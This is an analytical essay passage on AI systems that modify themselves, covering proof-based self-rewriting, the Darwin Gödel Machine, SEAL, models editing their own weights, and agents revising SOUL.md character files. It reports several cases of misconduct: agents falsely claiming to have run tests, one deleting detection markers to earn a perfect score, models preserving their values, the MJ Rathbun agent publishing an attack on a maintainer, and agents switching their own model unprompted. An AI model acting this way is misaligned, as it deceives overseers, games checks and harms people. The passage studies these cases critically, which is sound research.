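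It may also be hard to build a useful agent that doesn't mind losing its goal. The obvious design, which scores each step by whatever goal the agent has then, produces the hedonistic agent, which would switch to an easy goal as soon as it could. One of Southan's critics said that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet found a satisfying formal description of an agent that is indifferent to such changes. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that researchers can now test such ideas on language models that use tools. In some experiments, models have acted to preserve their existing values.

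## Agents that rewrite their own code or weights

An agent that judges a rewrite by its present utility function still has to find out what the rewrite will do. It could require a proof that the new version is better, or test the new version by running it and counting its successes. A proof gives a stronger guarantee, but nobody knows how to find one for most useful changes. The programs and models that have rewritten themselves rely on tests.

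### Rewriting only after a proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, which he named after the logician Kurt Gödel. His paper *Gödel Machines* describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary method for solving problems, a utility function and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the computer's hardware, the program's own code and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. While the problem solver works, a second component searches for a new program p and a proof of this statement:

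U(switch to p now) > U(keep the present code and go on searching)

Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and solves 10 problems an hour. It finds a program that solves 12 an hour, so switching now would give 12,000 solutions instead of 10,000. But if its axioms imply that two more hours of searching would turn up a program that solves 15 an hour, waiting would give 2 × 10 + 998 × 15 = 14,990 solutions, so the machine can't prove that it should switch now. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber claims that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal. It can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one, because its proof has already taken the value of further searching into account.

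The machine can even delete the component that finds the proofs, as Schmidhuber notes in his essay on the history and future of AI, *2006* (2007). If it had only an hour left to run, for example, it might have a better use for the memory. Like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, it can also replace its utility function, but only after proving that the change raises utility as measured by its current one.

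The Gödel machine's guarantee depends on its axioms being true. If they wrongly state that the memory chips never fail, the machine's proofs may not hold for its actual hardware. Schmidhuber also holds that if the machine can't find a provably useful rewrite, humans won't find one either. This is plausible for rewrites that humans could prove useful from the same axioms. But programmers accept most improvements because the new version worked when they tried it, and the Gödel machine would have to reject these.

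### Trusting a successor's proofs

The machine's comparison also depends on what the rewritten machine would prove and do. This leads to a difficulty that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, especially if the successor is cleverer, so it needs a general argument. The argument would be that the successor acts only when T proves the action is safe, and whatever T proves is true, so everything the successor does will be safe.

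The agent already relies on T, so it seems harmless to assume that whatever T proves is true. But the agent has to prove this within T, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. For any statement P:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

T can therefore prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can also prove P itself. If T could prove this for every statement P, it would prove every statement, including false ones such as "It is safe to drink bleach", so a proof in T would be no evidence that a statement is true.

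Löb's theorem has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "If T proves S, then P". Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Then:

1. If T proves S, it can also check that proof, so it proves that it proves S. Together with S, this gives a proof of P.
2. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "If T proves S, then T proves P".
3. Combining this with the assumption, T proves "If T proves S, then P".
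4. That sentence is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. T can check this proof too, so by the third step it proves P.

The agent could avoid the obstacle by reasoning in a stronger system than its successor does. If T₁ is T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, an agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can only approve one that uses a still weaker system. An agent that has 100 such axioms, each stating that whatever the system below it proves is true, can start a chain of 100 successors, the last of which can't approve another. Self-improvement instead requires each version to be at least as capable as the one before.

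An agent can avoid the problem when its successor makes the same choices faster, because it only has to prove that the two programs give the same output. Later researchers found partial solutions, such as agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements instead of requiring proofs. An agent that only tests its successor avoids the problem altogether, but it learns only how the successor performs on the cases it tests.

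### Keeping what scores well

In May 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent, meaning a program that uses a language model to edit software, and the software it edits is its own. The weights of the language model stay fixed. The changes are to the Python code around it, which contains the agent's instructions and tools. The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with one, and repeats a loop:

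1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight that rises with its score s, from 0 to 1, and falls with the number of children c it already has:

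weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c)

An agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that scores 0.4 and has no children gets about 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick it. The formula gives weaker agents a chance of being picked because one of them may contain a feature that becomes useful several generations later.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agents could view part of a file instead of all of it, and make several attempts at a task and choose the best. By Koch's definitions these are structural changes, because an agent with better editing tools uses them when it next edits itself.

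The researchers also tested two restricted versions on SWE-bench. The score reached 23% when they kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, and 39% when the original agent made all the changes, so that no agent edited itself. Self-editing therefore helped, but the version with an unchanging editor still achieved 19 points of the full version's 30-point gain.

A benchmark score can also reward the wrong thing. Some of the agents claimed to have run tests on their code when they had not. The researchers had the system try to reduce these false claims, which it detected from markers in the log. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. A proof searcher whose axioms described what the researchers wanted would not have accepted this change, but nobody knows how to write such axioms.

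In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark that the SWE-bench tasks came from. OpenAI found that language models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. The first and last agents used the same language model, so memorised answers can't easily explain the whole rise. But the 50% score is a poor guide to how many real bugs the agent could fix, and faulty tests may have favoured some agents over better ones.

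### A model that writes its own lessons

SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT published in June 2025, changes a model's weights. In an inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit" containing training material and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. Given a paragraph about an old city, it might write separate statements about the city's age, location and importance. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* compares this to a student rewriting a textbook as notes. An ordinary training program then uses the self-edit to adjust the model's weights, and the updated model answers questions without seeing the passage.

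An outer loop teaches the model to write better notes. It generates several self-edits for each passage, keeps those that led to better answers and trains the model to write more like them. If θ stands for the weights before a self-edit and θ′ for the weights after it, the reward is roughly:

r = 1 if the model with θ′ does better than the model with θ, and 0 otherwise

The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. It answered about 33% of the questions correctly without any update, and training on the passage itself hardly helped. Training on notes the model wrote before the outer loop had trained it raised the score to 39.7%, and using notes it wrote afterwards raised it to 47.0%. Notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%, so the small model had learned to write notes that helped it about as much as a stronger model's.

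In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports a success rate of 72.5%, compared with 20% before the model had learned to write self-edits. The researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right training. They used eight of these for the final test, with five self-edits each, so the model succeeded 29 times out of 40.

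The model does not choose whether to learn something. It writes the notes when the system asks for them, and gradient descent then updates its weights. The design also does nothing to protect earlier learning, and El Español notes that the model's performance on earlier tasks fell considerably with successive updates. The researchers hope that future models will decide, partway through an answer, whether an update is worth making.

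### A large model edits a small one

A model could also change weights directly, without training. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab published a blog post, "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming", in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 0.8 billion weights. If we count only the small model as the system, the change came from outside it.

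The small model often repeated itself without ever reaching an answer. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the repair in *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* ("Like gene editing for neural networks", 2026). Working in Python, Astra studied the small model's answers to practice problems and traced the repetition to one direction in the outputs of layers 15 and 19. Astra then changed 131,072 of the model's weights, or 0.016%. The successful session lasted about 20.3 hours, according to Inc. Russia.

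| Test of the small model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The result in the last row explains most of the others, because a model that fails to finish 93% of its answers will get almost everything wrong, even if it is good at mathematics. The same method brought no meaningful gain on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeated itself, because its mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause that Astra could remove.

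*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a critic who found that the gain shrinks sharply when the small model generates its answers with different sampling settings. The paper also notes that Takehi and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once.

Other parts of the post held up better. Takehi and colleagues had asked Astra to write, in a single reply, all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, and the network scored 517. Goworek and colleagues made three new attempts, which scored 514, 550 and 307. Two language models then translated one of these networks back into a short program that chose the same move in all 49,189 game positions tested. Astra had apparently thought of a rule, such as moving to where the ball will land, and coded it as weights. When the researchers asked for a network that recognises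 handwritten digits, a task for which nobody knows a simple rule, Astra's attempts averaged 50%, while a network of the same shape scored 97% after ordinary training.

Direct editing therefore seems to work best when someone can describe the change briefly. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of editing, found that models still lack the precision to fix a network's faults without causing serious damage elsewhere.

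### A model works on its own weights

Takehi and colleagues left open for future research whether a model could edit itself. Two weeks later, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the same family with 27 billion weights, had edited itself.

The model works in a session of many turns. It begins with a diagnosis, for which it has already answered 256 mathematics problems. It receives the graded answers and a count of those that ran out of tokens, the words and word fragments in which a language model writes. On each turn it explains briefly what it will do next, then does one of three things:

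- It runs Python code that can read its weights and write new values for them.
- It answers practice problems with its original weights, its edited weights or both.
- It reads its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, for texts of its choice.

It may run code up to 200 times and use the other two actions up to 20 times combined. The edits affect only these test runs. The model that does the thinking keeps its original weights throughout the session, so a bad edit can't impair its judgment of that edit. Koch similarly suggests that a system try out changes on an isolated copy.

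The Python environment switches off gradients and refuses any code that computes them or runs an optimizer, so the model can't use gradient descent. It also blocks access to the internet and to other models. The model may not edit the first and last parts of the network, or multiply a whole block of weights by one number, which would act like changing how randomly it picks its words. Every new value therefore comes from code that the model wrote. It often used a formula that the researchers supplied:

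W′ = W − αuuᵀW

Here W is a matrix of weights, u is a unit vector in the space of hidden states, and α is the fraction of the output's component along u to remove. For example, if W's output was (3, 4), u is (1, 0) and α is 0.05, the new output is (2.85, 4).

### The paired test

To find out whether an edit helps, the model answers the same problems with and without it, using the same random seeds. Let g be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with the superscript 1 for the edited weights and 0 for the original ones. For problem i, answered n times with each set of weights, the change is:

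dᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (g¹ᵢⱼ − g⁰ᵢⱼ)

The estimated effect of the edit over m problems, and its standard error, are:

δ = (1/m) Σᵢ dᵢ

SE = √[Σᵢ (dᵢ − δ)² / (m(m − 1))]

Suppose the model answers each of four problems twice before the edit and twice after it. The edit gives it one more correct answer on two of the problems and makes no difference to the other two, so the changes in accuracy are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The average gain is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14. The gain is less than twice its standard error, so four problems are too few to show that the edit works.

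In its first session, the 27B model worked out that it was losing marks mainly on answers it never finished. One of them repeated the same four sentences, including "I will output the response", until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. The model found that its hidden states repeated every 32 tokens during this loop. It wrote an edit to weaken the pattern, which helped on ten looping problems it had picked but made almost no difference on a broader set of thirty. It decided to withdraw the edit, but the framework failed to run the command, which was in its last message, so Fan and colleagues counted the decision instead of the saved file.

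These tests were slow, so in a second session the researchers limited each answer to 4,096 tokens. The model first edited late layers, where finished and unfinished answers differed most, but most of these edits made it worse. It then tried layer 8, where it compared its hidden states for 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and removed 5% of the direction that separated them. This edit helped in all three tests, so the model submitted it. On 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. Luck alone would produce a gain that large about 4% of the time.

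### Eight sessions, three edits

The larger gains came after the researchers changed the procedure. The model could now compare up to four edits at once, and the framework tested its chosen edit on 256 reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In the first eight sessions of this kind, the model withdrew five times:

| Session | Edit | Change on reserved problems (points) | Accuracy on the 490 problems |
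|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise the time-step bias by 3 in 7 layers | +2.5 | 57.8% |
| 2 | Subtract five times the output along one direction in layer 63 | +6.6 | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | – | Withdrawn |
| 5 | Change the decay rate in 1 layer | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 6 | Change the decay rate in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 8 | Raise the time-step bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | 63.8% |

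The time-step bias affects how quickly some layers lose earlier text. According to the model's explanation, raising it speeds up this loss, which makes long reasoning less likely to get stuck. The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be due to chance, but the gain in session 1 could be.

Each of the eight sessions in Fan and colleagues' experiment started from the original weights and differed only in its random seed, so no session built on an earlier edit. In their chart, each submitted edit replaces the one before, and they emphasise that the accuracy of the "model in use" only rises. Three results in random order have a one in six chance of rising each time, so the upward trend is weak evidence of anything. If a withdrawal counts as no change, the average gain over the eight sessions is (0.5 + 4.0 + 6.6)/8, or about 1.4 points. Two sessions under an earlier version of the procedure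 had also ended without an edit.

The check on the reserved problems was useful, but the model could not use it to tell the worst submitted edit from the best. Both showed a gain of 2.5 points, with a standard error of 1.2, though on new problems the worst gained 0.5 points and the best 6.6. One reason may be that the check limited answers to 4,096 tokens, while the final evaluation allowed 16,384.

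The best edit also seems to have helped the model finish more of its answers, with little effect on its mathematics. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, but accuracy among finished answers was 86% both before the edit (57.2/66.4) and after it (63.8/73.9). It was also 86% in session 2. The edit was still a real improvement, since it raised overall accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. But running out of tokens is the same kind of fault that Astra repaired in the smaller model, and the result leaves open whether a model could edit itself to solve problems that it finishes and gets wrong.

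### Repairing a damaged copy

An unsuccessful session is hard to interpret, because there may be no small edit that could fix the fault. The researchers therefore created a fault with a known cause. In a copy of the 27B model, they replaced eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers whose spread was 200 times normal. The copy could no longer solve any of its problems. It lost track of numbers, for example reading 11/125 as 1/125, and then broke off or repeated itself. The researchers told the original model that some values in a copy of its weights were corrupted, but not which ones.

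The model first suspected the earliest layers, but its edits there failed. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 times the median in the others. The model capped the weights in the damaged matrix at 15 times the median. It did the same in 19 other matrices because it thought the damage was widespread.

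| Version of the model | Accuracy on 200 new problems |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 58.5% |
| Damaged | 0% |
| With the model's full repair | 33.0% |
| With only its change to the damaged matrix | 55.0% |
| With only its changes to the other 19 | 0.5% |

The model had found the right matrix, but it would have done much better if it had stopped there. The repair also improved performance on tasks the model had never tested. On six sets of questions about images, the damaged copy scored 7.3%, the repaired copy 70.2% and the undamaged model 84.3%.

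The new values bore no resemblance to the original ones, so the model had not recovered what the damage destroyed. It had reduced the effect of the eight rows enough for the rest of the network to work around them. The fault was also unusually easy to notice. When the researchers tried random numbers with 20 or 60 times the normal spread, the copy did about as well as the undamaged model. And the model that repaired the copy was itself running on healthy weights. A model damaged badly enough to need repair might be unable to write the code.

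### What the smaller models did

The researchers gave the same tasks to versions with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights:

| Model | Code runs that failed | Tests of its edits | Result on its own weights | Result on its damaged copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 90% | 0 | No edit | No edit |
| 4B | 12% | 17 | Withdrew its edits | Stayed at 0% |
| 9B | 37% | 18 | Fell from 47.5% to 0% | Stayed at 0% |
| 27B, first session | 25% | 5 | Withdrew its edit | Rose from 0% to 33.0% |

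The 2B model described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights" and never ran a test. The 4B model's edits were mostly guesses, such as adding random noise. In all 17 of its tests, the edited version solved no problems while the original solved 40% to 50%, yet the model kept adding edits until it had changed 240 blocks of weights. It withdrew them at the end. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests couldn't detect whether an edit had ruined it. It concluded that its changes had either made things worse or had no effect, and submitted them anyway.

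These sessions suggest that self-repair depends less on being able to alter weights than on testing the changes sensibly and acting on the results. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, which is plausible, but each smaller model had only one full session on its own weights and one on a damaged copy. The 27B model also failed to improve its own weights at the same token limit. It succeeded only at a lower limit, at which the smaller models were never tested. The repair task is a fairer comparison, and only the largest model made any progress on it. All four models also come from one family, and the practice problems were all mathematics.

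### Whether the model was needed

As of 26 November 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the Rio Times' automated newsroom, found no independent replication and noted that the work had not been peer reviewed.

Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, makes the more basic objection that the improvement comes from the algebra, which a fixed procedure can do without a language model. Yao's procedure measures every matrix, looks for signs of particular faults, applies a standard correction for the fault it finds and restores the old weights if a test shows no gain. One of its first steps is to compare each matrix's largest weight with its median, which is how the 27B model found the damage after more than twenty turns. Another correction adjusts the time-step bias, as the model did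 in sessions 1 and 8. In Yao's tests, the procedure chose the right kind of correction 83.3% of the time, while a 27B language model with the same tools did so 33.3% of the time.

Yao also objects that the earlier experiments did not compare a model's edits with other methods that used the same amount of computation. Without that comparison, a sceptic could say that the model tried several changes and kept the luckiest. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) similarly argues that a search may find a helpful edit without any understanding of the network. In one case, the model identified the damaged matrix from a measurement before any edit had worked, which is evidence that it was not only searching. The evidence is weaker for session 8, where the winning edit was a single uniform change to 48 layers.

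Yao's procedure also has an advantage over the 27B model, which had to choose what to measure. The procedure's designer knew from the earlier work which faults to expect and built in a correction for each, much as Sussman supplied HACKER with its types of bug. The procedure can't correct a fault outside Yao's list, but a model might still find something to try.

### A motive or an instruction

In the message that opened each session, the researchers told the model that the weights were its own and asked it to get better at competition mathematics by changing them. They recommended that it start with wrong and unfinished answers, find the components responsible, and keep an edit only if it helped on new problems. They wanted edits that clearly reduced the number of answers lost to the diagnosed failure without significantly lowering accuracy, and asked for no edit if the model couldn't achieve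 both. The researchers therefore supplied the desire to improve, much of the method and the standard for evaluating edits. The five withdrawals also followed their instructions, though they might look like self-restraint.

In Doyle's recipe, one of SEAN's own policies turns a finding about SEAN into a reason to change. Here the researchers' message supplied the reason. The model itself then decided what was wrong, chose the layer and the size of the change, wrote the code and judged the tests. Someone whose employer sends him on a public speaking course can still form a real intention to stop mumbling. Similarly, the model seems to have formed an intention to change, although it was serving a goal that someone else gave it. The edits are also recorded as code, so an engineer can read or undo them, as Doyle wanted for SEAN.

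It is less clear that the model's edits depended on the weights being its own. It wrote its diagnosis in the first person ("my reasoning is sound but I'm too verbose"), but the researchers had already told it in their message that the network was its own. Astra used much the same method on another model's weights. The 27B model's measurements of its hidden states did help cause its edits, which is what Koch requires of reflective change. But those measurements would presumably have led to the same edits if the researchers had told the model that the network belonged to someone else. Rerunning the session with that one sentence changed would test this.

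To test for a motive, researchers could give the model the same tools during an unrelated task, without mentioning editing. If it noticed that it kept running out of tokens and stopped to fix the cause, the idea of editing itself would at least have come from the model, though its training might have taught it to fix whatever gets in the way of a task. If it carried on without fixing the problem and lost marks, it would have the skill to change itself but no policy that gave it a reason to use that skill.

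## Agents that edit the text describing their character

Most people who run an AI agent can't edit its weights, but many agents can change their own behavior by editing a text file. OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets a language model read messages, run commands and post online from someone's computer. It keeps a description of the agent's character in a file called SOUL.md. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, which new users start from, ends with the lines "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." The 27B model edited its weights because researchers asked it to in that session, but an OpenClaw agent reads this invitation every time it starts.

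### What the agent loads and what it keeps

A language model remembers nothing from an earlier session unless a program gives it the text again. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* (2026), a template for working instructions, had the agent read these files at the start of every session:

- SOUL.md, which describes the agent
- USER.md, which describes the person it is helping
- its notes from today and yesterday
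- MEMORY.md, but only in a direct chat with its user

Suppose an agent makes a joke in a work channel on Monday and its user complains. If the agent only promises to stop, the promise is lost when the conversation ends. If it adds "No jokes in work channels" to SOUL.md, it will read that line on Tuesday and probably follow it, even though its weights haven't changed.

In Hermes Agent, by contrast, the user writes SOUL.md and the agent writes MEMORY.md, its notes on what it has learned, according to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* When a session starts, the program copies both files into the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation. A note the agent saves during a session goes to disk immediately but enters the system prompt only in the next session. Users can require the agent to get their approval before it saves anything.

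Reloading can fail too. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, a 2026 paper on identity in persistent agents, cites a bug report about a program that did not reload SOUL.md when it resumed an old session. An agent with this bug could save a new description of its character and keep working without it.

The OpenClaw template also includes a request that the agent tell its user if it changes SOUL.md, but the agent may not follow it. The template doesn't include instructions to record the reason for a change or to test whether the change helped. SEAN would have kept a reason for every new policy, so that it could later trace a bad policy back to the decision behind it.

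### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. As Willison (2026) reported, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The agent later published an apology.

Shambaugh investigated the agent in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent's GitHub account had been active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared 8 hours into that stretch. The operator then came forward anonymously with an account of the experiment and a copy of the agent's SOUL.md. They described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and left the agent running for six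 days after the attack.

Some of the story is on public record, but much of it rests on the operator's word:

| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent's account proposed the code and linked to the attack after Shambaugh closed the proposal | Public GitHub record |
| The account was active for 59 hours | GitHub activity data |
| The operator neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand | Operator's claim |
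| The operator usually sent replies of five to ten words | Operator's claim |
| The text of SOUL.md | Operator's copy; the agent posted a matching one without the last several lines |
| Who wrote the more combative lines | Unknown |

The operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it comes between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not".

The file opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It tells the agent to have strong opinions, push back when it is right, champion free speech, and not be an asshole. In the statements that The Shamblog quotes, the operator neither claims nor denies writing any particular line. They told Shambaugh that they didn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. They also said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network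 for AI agents, and might have picked things up there.

"Your a scientific programming God" and "1st ammendment" look like a person's mistakes, while many of the other lines read like a language model's prose. But that prose could have come from the template. The invitation to update the file and the request to tell the user both come from the template, so they are no evidence that this agent ever edited anything.

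The file also lacks a safeguard that appears in a later copy of OpenClaw's template: "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." If the operator's starting version had this line, either a person or the agent removed it. In any case, the operator discouraged the agent from asking. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

Shambaugh thought there was a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. If the agent did act without instructions, he thought the operator had most likely written several lines of the file describing its character and the agent had added or changed others. This is reasonable, but his evidence that the agent acted alone is much better than his evidence that it edited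 its character. A person could hardly have kept up that pace for 59 hours, which supports the first claim, but the second is harder to check because nobody has published earlier versions of the file.

If the agent did add the two lines, either it didn't tell the operator or the operator didn't take note. In a blog post about its own configuration, the agent left the file's authorship open: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." Dated copies of each version would have settled the question. Without them, MJ Rathbun is a poor example of an agent changing its own values, though it is a good example of one acting on a character file.

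### Lessons that outlive their evidence

Jack Parnell, a developer in England, set up the agent ColonistOne in February 2026 to promote a social media site for AI agents. The agent runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models. In answers to Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*, it wrote that it keeps about 460 notes, most of them rules learned from its own mistakes. Without them, it expected to "repeat old mistakes and forget promises."

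Between June and September the agent sent 2,150 emails, nearly all to researchers. By its account, each of these began by describing something that had gone wrong in its work, then asked whether it had rediscovered a known result and, if not, what it should read. About 60 researchers replied, some of them angrily. If the account is accurate, ColonistOne went further than most of the programs in earlier sections, because it sought outside criticism of its lessons as well as recording them.

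The account is hard to check, even for ColonistOne, because the detailed logs of its sessions disappear after 30 days. When the newspaper asked ColonistOne why it had stopped sending letters, it answered that the logs from that week were gone and that its notes contained no decision to stop. A rule in its notes can therefore outlast the record of the mistake that led to it. SEAN would drop a belief once the reason for it was no longer valid, but ColonistOne may be unable to discover that a rule rests on a misunderstanding unless the note describes what happened.

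Nobody has reported testing whether the notes work. Parnell could run two copies of the agent, one with the notes and one without, on tasks like those that originally went wrong. If both made the same mistakes, the 460 rules would be more a record of past mistakes than a set of skills.

### What agents write when they may revise themselves

For a controlled test, researchers need to know exactly what each file contained at the start. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave 25 simulated characters a fixed original profile and a current profile that they could edit. Each profile listed values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless, and one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played all of them. They lived on a grid where they had to find water or die.

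Each agent scored its new memories from 1 to 10 for importance. When the total reached a threshold, the program showed the agent both profiles and some of its important memories, and asked whether it wanted to revise the current profile. If every memory scored 8, it would take five memories to reach a threshold of 40 and 19 to reach a threshold of 150.

| Threshold | Agents that revised their profile, out of 25 | Average time of first revision (turns) |
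|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 |

Only 8 of the 75 profiles changed in these 40-turn runs. Much of the difference between the rows comes from the schedule, because an agent that does not reach the threshold cannot revise its profile.

In nine longer runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, with 27, concerned self-deception. One character, Seraveth, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." This resembles what Frankfurt calls a second-order desire, since it concerns how the character wants to be motivated. But the prompt had asked each agent to compare its old and new selves, which invites confession, and the model's training may favour such language. The researchers also chose the self-deception category after reading the additions, and nobody has independently repeated the coding.

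Ruthless characters sometimes added kinder boundaries to their profiles, but counting all new boundaries overstates this change. In one run they gained nine boundaries overall, while the number protecting other people rose by only one. Ng and colleagues warn that an edited profile does not show that an agent's values or conduct have changed.

Agents can also drift without editing their character file. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summaries distort what an agent has stored. For example, "prefers the train for short trips" might become "prefers the train" and then "refuses to fly". Even an accurate memory can affect unrelated tasks. An agent might give a hospital the cheapest backup plan because its user once asked for a cheap hotel. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 105 scenarios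 where a stored preference, such as a wish to save money, was irrelevant to the task. These preferences worsened the models' tool settings at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

### Putting the old text back

A text file seems easy to repair, because the user can restore an earlier version. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether the agent's behaviour would return with it. The original description asked for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and the edited one asked for short, decisive answers. Tallam made the edit, so this was not self-modification. With the edited description in place, the agent met users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it decided which of these exchanges to remember. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories. A second language model scored the answers to five difficult workplace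 questions:

| Condition | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The share of the change that remained was:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Restoring SOUL.md left about two-thirds of the shift in place, so it may not be enough if the agent also keeps a memory. It is less clear whether the edit caused the shift, because the memories were of users who wanted quick, confident answers, and an agent with the original description might have stored the same ones. Tallam didn't include that comparison.

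In a second experiment, with two other models, even more of the change remained, but this is weaker evidence. The memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers, written beforehand and unrelated to the edit. Once Tallam restored the original description, nothing from the edited one was left, so the models' answers may have differed from the originals only because the prompt now contained 50 extra items. Tallam accepts that the experiment can't rule this out.

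### Noticing that something needs changing

OpenClaw's template invites the agent to revise itself, but an agent might also work out unprompted that its own settings are limiting what it can do. Fronsdal and Lindner (2024), in *MISR*, gave models tasks that they could complete only by changing their own configuration, for instance by raising a limit on how many messages they could send. No model succeeded in any of ten attempts at the hardest versions, which gave the fewest hints. Those models are now old, and in September 2026 the AI security company Irregular reported that agents in its tests had replaced their own underlying model without being told to, according to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*.

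### When the developer holds the pen

Anthropic also describes its models' character in a text, but the models can't rewrite it. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude, a long document describing the values and conduct it wants from Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training, so it affects Claude's weights. An OpenClaw user can change an agent's character in a minute by editing SOUL.md, but adding a sentence to the constitution doesn't change a model that Anthropic has already trained.

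In the constitution, Anthropic encourages Claude to explore and question its values, and hopes that Claude will come to endorse them as its own. Anthropic collects feedback on the text from current Claude models and wants to develop more formal ways of doing so. It wants to know where Claude disagrees, and says this could change its decisions. In Doyle's sequence, Claude can therefore examine its values and find fault with them, but Anthropic forms and carries out the intention to change them.

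This arrangement would have prevented at least one problem in the MJ Rathbun case, since a developer that revises a published document can keep every version. But as the constitution acknowledges, Claude's approval is weak evidence that the text is right, because training on a text makes a model more likely to agree with it. Claude's disagreement is more informative, because it appears despite the training.

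### A new desire or a new instruction

Tallam points out that an agent may act on a change to its self-description immediately, because it reads the description before every task. A person who writes "I am patient" in a diary, by contrast, is no more patient the next morning. In the first experiment, editing the description alone raised the score for decisiveness from 2 to 7.

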